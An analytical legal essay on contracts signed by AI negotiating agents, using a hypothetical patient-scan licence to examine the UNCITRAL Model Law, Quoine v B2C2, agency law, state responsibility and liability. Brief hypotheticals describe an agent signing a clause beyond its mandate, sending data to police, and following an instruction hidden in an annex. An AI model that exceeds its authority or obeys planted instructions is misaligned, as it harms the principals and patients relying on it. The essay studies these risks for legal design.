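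Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because nobody reviewed what the system did. The court can still reject it on other grounds. If A's law required the health minister to personally approve every licence of patient data, a licence without her approval could still be invalid.

Article 7 determines who is legally responsible for the act of signing when an agent signs. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. Otherwise, the law attributes the act to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide suggests identifying the person with the strongest link to the act, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. The agency deployed its agent, set its limits and receives the fee, so the signature is the agency's, even if a software company runs the agent on its own servers. An unexpected result doesn't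 by itself change that. Attribution only identifies the person behind an act, and other rules determine what that person owes.

Article 8 covers unexpected actions. It is optional because some of those involved in the drafting thought existing law was sufficient and a new rule might interfere with it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the institute cannot rely on something the agency's agent did if two conditions hold:

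- the agency could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the institute knew, or should have known, that the agency didn't expect it.

### A clause outside the mandate

Suppose a fault in the software that enforces the mandate lets the agency's agent sign a version of the agreement with an extra clause, clause 22, which allows the institute to use the scans in a second study. Any use beyond the named study is a reserved matter, and the director never saw the clause.

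Under Article 5, the agency can't escape the clause merely because nobody read it. Under Article 7, the signature still counts as the agency's, even though the agent exceeded its mandate. The agency's best argument therefore rests on Article 8.

The agency can easily show that the institute should have known of the error, because the agency disclosed its reserved matters before the talks and the institute never received the director's written decision on a second study. It is harder for the agency to show that it could not reasonably have expected the error. The institute could cite Liu's experiment with consumer agents and argue that anyone who uses an AI negotiator in 2026 should expect it to skip a required approval occasionally. The agency could reply that it had installed separate software to prevent this. The guide offers the agency some support, as it records a view that an action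 is unexpected if the party, had it known, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms.

If the agency wins, the institute can't rely on clause 22. The guide allows a party to disown a single term in this way, so the rest of the licence could remain in force.

An error over the fee could end differently. If the agent accepts €2.9 million, which is below the agency's secret minimum of €3 million, the agency has to honour the price because the institute had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent accepts €29,000 for the same archive, the institute should realise that something has gone wrong. A disclosed limit therefore protects the agency much better than a secret one, as with a treaty envoy's instructions.

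Whatever happens between the parties, the agency can't use its agent as an excuse with A's privacy regulator. Under Article 10, using an automated system doesn't by itself relieve anyone of the consequences of breaking the law.

### Quoine v B2C2

Article 8 depends on what people knew or expected, which is hard to establish when nobody was watching. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which a court would look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but left the matter to judges. The best-known case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

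Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. B2C2's programmer had set the software to offer ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each if there were too few orders from other traders to calculate a price. In April 2017 one ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin. A fault at Quoine then cut off the price data that supported its market, and most orders disappeared. Quoine's software classed some customers who had borrowed to trade as short of collateral, and bought ether for them at the prices that remained. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

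Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The majority disagreed, reasoning that B2C2's software always produced the same output from the same input, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had added the fallback price as a precaution and did not know that anyone would buy at it by mistake. Quoine had therefore breached its contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that such a trader would have recognised a serious error at once.

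The majority's method, which relies on what the programmer knew, works poorly for language models. Nobody at the institute programs a response to an offer of €29,000, so the programmer's knowledge reveals very little. Article 8 is closer to Mance's approach because it also covers what a party should have known. A court could ask what a competent official would have thought of the price, but it would still have to decide whether to imagine her seeing it when the agreement was signed or the next morning.

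### Terms the parties can write themselves

The agency and the institute could adopt much of the Model Law by contract, without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are writing terms for this purpose, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, for the European Law Institute (ELI) in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that ELI's governing bodies have not approved. The terms are meant for deals between businesses, so a public agency would have to adapt them.

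The draft contains three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice between them could decide who bears the agent's errors.

| An outcome is unexpected if it departs from | Agent signs clause 22, despite a disclosed limit | Agent accepts €2.9 million, below a secret limit |
|---|---|---|
| The uses or settings stated in the contract | Yes, if the contract lists the reserved matters | No |
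| What the parties could reasonably expect | Probably | Probably not |
| The settings or goals chosen by the user | Yes | Arguably yes |

The institute should reject the definition based on the user's settings, because that definition might let the agency cancel a deal made in good faith by producing a limit the institute had never seen.

The draft also offers four ways to handle an unexpected outcome:

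- The agency automatically escapes the legal effects.
- The agency objects promptly, and the two parties review the action and may agree to release it.
- The agency escapes the effects and gives prompt notice, but may instead choose to accept them.
- The agency escapes the effects only if it gives prompt notice.

I expect the last option to work best for the licence. Automatic escape leaves the institute unsure which clauses are valid, and a joint review achieves little if the parties disagree. An option to accept the outcome lets the agency keep errors that favour it and cancel the others. The parties should also replace "prompt" with a specific number of days.

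Another term lets the parties list the systems each side may use. A party that uses an unlisted system could have to compensate the other for any losses and lose its right to argue that the outcome was unexpected. The list would need to cover updates, because a developer could replace the agency's model during the talks. None of these terms would bind outsiders, so a patient could still sue.

### Where the Model Law applies

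It is unclear whether any state has enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's overview of which states have adopted its texts, published on 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026), has no column for the Model Law.

Mauritius has adopted a similar rule on validity. Under its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, a court can't reject a contract between two automated systems solely because no person reviewed it. The act has no rule on attribution or unexpected actions. It lets a person withdraw a typing error made while dealing with an automated system, but this doesn't help when both sides use software. The act takes effect only on a date the government proclaims. Its rule on validity closely follows a 2005 UN convention on electronic communications, which was in force in 18 states when UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law.

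Other routes may be faster. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade also covers automated contracting, according to the law journal CILJ. In a May note, UNCITRAL (2026) outlines a single text that would combine its six laws and conventions on electronic commerce, including this one. Until more states adopt common rules, each will apply its own to declarations made by machines. In *From Code to Consent*, Kern regards this as an obstacle to trade.

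### The dispute over agency law

UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own. Some lawyers would rather use the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Lee writes in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that many find this framework intuitive and useful, while many others are sceptical.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and economics to identify what can go wrong. An agent may know things that its principal doesn't, misuse its discretion, act disloyally or delegate badly. A principal can control a human agent with pay, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit, but Kolt argues that these may fail with software that acts very fast, in very many places and for reasons nobody can interpret.

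Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, respond to scholars who want regulation before AI agents cause havoc. They use agency law to identify problems and then look to computer science for solutions. Their earlier *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that agency law and computer science both recognise the difficulty of instructions that don't cover every case. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that, because nobody can foresee every complication, it is better to update agency law step by step than to design a new framework from scratch.

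The leading sceptic is Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, explains her argument and largely agrees. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes duties to the principal and must be able to pay for losses it causes. An AI system isn't a person and owns nothing, and only a legislature can change that, however sophisticated the software becomes. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all influence what an AI agent does, whereas agency law assumes one principal and one agent.

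A legislature could create such a person. In July 2026 Delaware proposed a new kind of corporate entity for autonomous AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). But if the agency's agent were a separate company with €1,000 in the bank, the institute might have nobody to sue who could pay for the harm. Any such law should require enough capital or insurance to cover the harm the agent could do.

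DeMott accepts that parts of agency law may still be useful, such as *apparent authority*, which protects outsiders who reasonably rely on the impression a principal has given of its agent's powers. Mik objects that people often don't see a company and its software as separate. Her example is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and ordered the company to pay.

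Mik thinks apparent authority would be even harder to apply between two AI agents. Her objection is weaker in the hospital talks, because the agency told the institute in advance what its agent could and couldn't decide. Apparent authority would give much the same results there as Article 8. The agency could disown clause 22, which the institute knew was outside the agent's powers, but not the €2.9 million fee.

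The choice of theory matters more for *imputed knowledge*, the rule that a principal is treated as knowing what its agent knows. Suppose the institute sends 3,000 pages of annexes, and page 2,140 reveals that it shares research data with a defence laboratory. If agency law applied, a court could treat the agency as having known this, and the agency would struggle to claim later that the institute had concealed it. DeMott suggests that the rule could simplify lawsuits. Mik is more cautious, because "knowledge" in a neural network is hard to extract. The log could at least show whether the agent had opened page 2,140.

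### Which law and which court

Suppose A has enacted Articles 7 and 8, and B has no rule on the subject. In an EU court, Rome I would let the parties choose the law of the licence, but it doesn't cover whether an agent can bind a principal to an outsider. A court that treated the AI system as a legal agent might therefore have to look elsewhere for the law that governs its authority, while a court that treated it as a tool could apply the law of the contract. The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing A's law and writing an attribution procedure into the licence.

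They also need to choose who hears disputes. Each side may distrust the other's courts, and B's courts might not enforce a judgment from A. The usual solution is *arbitration*, in which the parties appoint private judges. Under the 1958 New York Convention, courts in more than 170 states must generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. But a court can refuse if enforcement would violate its own state's public policy. If arbitrators ordered the agency to give the institute copies of the scans, A's courts would probably refuse to enforce the order.

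Arbitration has other limits when one party is a public body. The agency usually couldn't claim state immunity over a commercial contract, but the institute still couldn't seize a public hospital to collect what it was owed. The patients aren't parties to the licence, so they can't take part in the arbitration, and a confidential hearing could hide the agency's mistakes from them. The licence should at least require the parties to publish the award.

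The agents could start an arbitration, since the Model Law covers automated steps to begin a dispute process under the contract, though not the whole process. Wolters Kluwer's *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting and the Road to Automated* finds that arbitration law still lags behind automation. A dispute over what the director meant by a reserved matter needs human arbitrators in any case.

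### When a state answers for its agent

A state that breaks a contract has not necessarily broken international law. But suppose A and B have a treaty that allows the use of patient data only for care and research. The agency's agent then sends A's police the scans of some of B's citizens who were treated in A. B could claim that A has breached the treaty.

The relevant rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments regard many of them as customary law. A state is responsible for an act if the law attributes it to the state and the act breaches one of its international obligations. The main rules of attribution are:

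- **Article 4** covers the state's organs, such as its ministries and agencies.
- **Article 5** covers other bodies that exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison.
- **Article 7** applies to both kinds of body even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in an official capacity.
- **Article 8** covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
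- **Article 11** covers conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The simplest argument for B is that the agency is an organ of A and the AI system is its tool. Article 4 then attributes the transfer to A, and under Article 7 this holds even if the mandate forbade the transfer. By contrast, an envoy without authority can't commit a state to a treaty unless the state confirms the act. A state can therefore be responsible when its AI agent breaks a treaty, even if it never lets AI agents sign treaties.

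One objection is that these articles refer to organs, entities and persons, and an AI system is none of these. A court could apply Article 8 by analogy and ask whether the state controlled the agent. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied a demanding version of this test, *effective control*, to US-supported rebels in Nicaragua. Applied to AI, that test would reward bad supervision, because a state could more easily deny controlling an agent it had given more freedom. Treating the agent as the agency's tool avoids this problem.

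Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent is hijacked. If spies from a third state take over the agent completely, the transfer looks like their act rather than A's. A might still be responsible for failing to protect the data if the treaty required it to. It is less clear who is responsible if the spies only hide an instruction in an annex and the agent follows it using the agency's credentials.

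States could settle such questions in advance, because special rules they agree between themselves override the Articles. The designated treaty central to *Treaty-Following AI* would be a natural place for a rule that each state is responsible for its agents, whoever built or hosts them.

A rule that counts everything an agent does as the state's conduct could also affect how the treaty is interpreted. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way states apply a treaty can influence its interpretation if it shows that they agree on the meaning. B might therefore argue that thousands of routine decisions by two agents had established a new reading of "research". To prevent this, the treaty should make states responsible for their agents' breaches without treating the agents' interpretations as evidence of what the states have agreed.

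A state responsible for harm must restore the earlier situation where possible and otherwise pay compensation. A can order its police to delete the scans, but B will find it hard to verify that no copy remains.

### Who chose the values in the mandate

A valid licence can rest on choices that few people in A know about. The director put a price on extra years of retention, chose the principles of fairness that her agent could accept and decided which matters to reserve. These are political choices about other people's medical records. An elected minister should approve them under his or her own name, so that voters know whom to hold responsible.

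Legislatures already review some international agreements. The British government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for treaties, but presidents make most international agreements without such a vote. Legislatures usually give contracts between public bodies even less attention.

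AI agents could widen this gap by making agreements easier to make. If the agency signs 500 data licences a year instead of five, no parliamentary committee can read them all. The legislature could instead approve a standard mandate, with a maximum retention period, a list of reserved matters and an expiry date, and then examine a random sample of the licences. It should still vote separately on any agreement that needs a change in the law or exceeds a set value. A standard mandate is a weaker safeguard than a vote on each deal, because 500 licences that are each acceptable can together give one foreign institute a copy of a whole country's medical history.

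The government can justify keeping the agency's fee limits secret during the talks, but it has no good reason to hide the reserved matters from the public. The agency has already shown them to the institute, so hiding them would leave A's patients knowing less about their own protection than a foreign research body does.

European Union governments adopted their negotiating mandate for trade talks with the United States in June 2013 but published it only in October 2014, after the text had leaked. For the scans, the agency could publish the reserved matters before the talks and the licence after signature. The agency's fee limits should stay secret for a few years because they would help the next buyer, but a parliamentary auditor could see them immediately.

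### Reconstructing a negotiation

If the dispute over clause 22 reaches arbitrators, they will need to know how the clause got into the licence. UNCITRAL's guide mentions operation logs and reports of malfunctions as useful information, but the Model Law leaves disclosure requirements to other laws. The guide also warns that a software supplier may hold information that the parties can't obtain. The licence should therefore require each side to keep:

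1. every version of its mandate, with the times of approval and revocation;
2. the version of the model, its settings and its full instructions;
3. every message, draft and attachment, in order;
4. the result of each rule check, with the version of the law used;
5. every conflict flag, with the documents the official opened and the answer she gave;
6. the signed text.

With these records, an investigator could find out which draft first included clause 22, which agent proposed it, and whether the blocking software ran. Rerunning the model would be a poor substitute because it might respond differently. The model's written reasoning can provide leads, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since it may omit something that influenced the result.

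Either side could also alter its records after a dispute begins. The agents could guard against this by exchanging a hash of the day's log every evening, which would expose any later change to the log without revealing its contents. Each side should keep the full records for the ten years of the licence and for as long afterwards as anyone can bring a claim.

### Who pays

Suppose the institute carries out the second study and publishes measurements that identify 400 patients. Compensation for the patients and a fine from A's regulator total €2 million. The patients would naturally seek compensation from the agency, which promised to protect their scans and is in their own country. The agency would then try to recover the money from others.

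The agency's best claim is against the institute, if the institute knew or should have known that clause 22 was unauthorised. The agency could also sue the company that supplied its agent. The Model Law does not affect such claims, but supply contracts often limit them. If the limit is one year's fee of €100,000, the agency has to find the other €1.9 million elsewhere. It may have no claim at all if its own staff misconfigured the blocking software.

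European product law would be little help to the patients. A new directive, which EU states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause injury, damage property or destroy data, but not for a breach of privacy alone. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

It makes sense for the agency to pay the patients first, because it chose to use the agent and patients can't be expected to investigate the software. But if the agency always bears the final cost, the developer has little reason to fix its product. The supply contract should make the developer reimburse the agency in full for harm caused by defects that reasonable testing would have revealed.

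Insurance would ensure that money is available, and an insurer might insist on tests before covering the agent. But insurers rely on most customers not making a claim in a given year. If 500 agencies use the same model and it misses the same kind of clause in each of their licences, losses of €2 million per agency would add up to €1 billion at once. The insurer would need to limit how many customers using the same model it covers.

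*Escrow* would protect the agency without a lawsuit in B. The institute would deposit, say, €500,000 with a neutral bank, which would return the money when the licence ends or pay it to the agency if arbitrators found a breach. If the institute could otherwise earn 4% a year on the money, the deposit would cost it €20,000 a year, or €200,000 over ten years. The agency might have to accept a lower fee in return. The deposit would cover only a quarter of the loss in this example, so it could supplement insurance but not replace it.

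### The official who approves everything

The result could be different if the agent had flagged clause 22 and an official had approved it. The agency could no longer say that the clause was unexpected, and it might blame the official for the harm. Whether that is fair depends on how she came to approve it.

Suppose the official received 300 flags in a 40-hour week. She would have eight minutes for each, whereas a €2,000 review by a lawyer who charges €250 an hour would take eight hours. Her approval may be enough to bind the agency, but she could not have examined the clause properly, even if the alerts hadn't worn her out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the official takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

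A person is fully responsible for an approval only if she had the information and the time to judge it, and could refuse without being punished. When these conditions are missing, much of the responsibility moves to the managers who set her workload and the minister who relied on her signature. She may still deserve some blame, for example, if she approved flags without opening them and told nobody that she couldn't keep up.

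The agency's records can help distinguish these cases. If the log shows that the official read the clause, asked a lawyer about it and took two hours, the decision was hers. If it shows that she approved forty flags in four minutes, the agency shouldn't present her signature as human oversight. The agency should set a daily limit on flags, let her return any she hasn't had time to read, and require the manager who sets the limit to sign for it.
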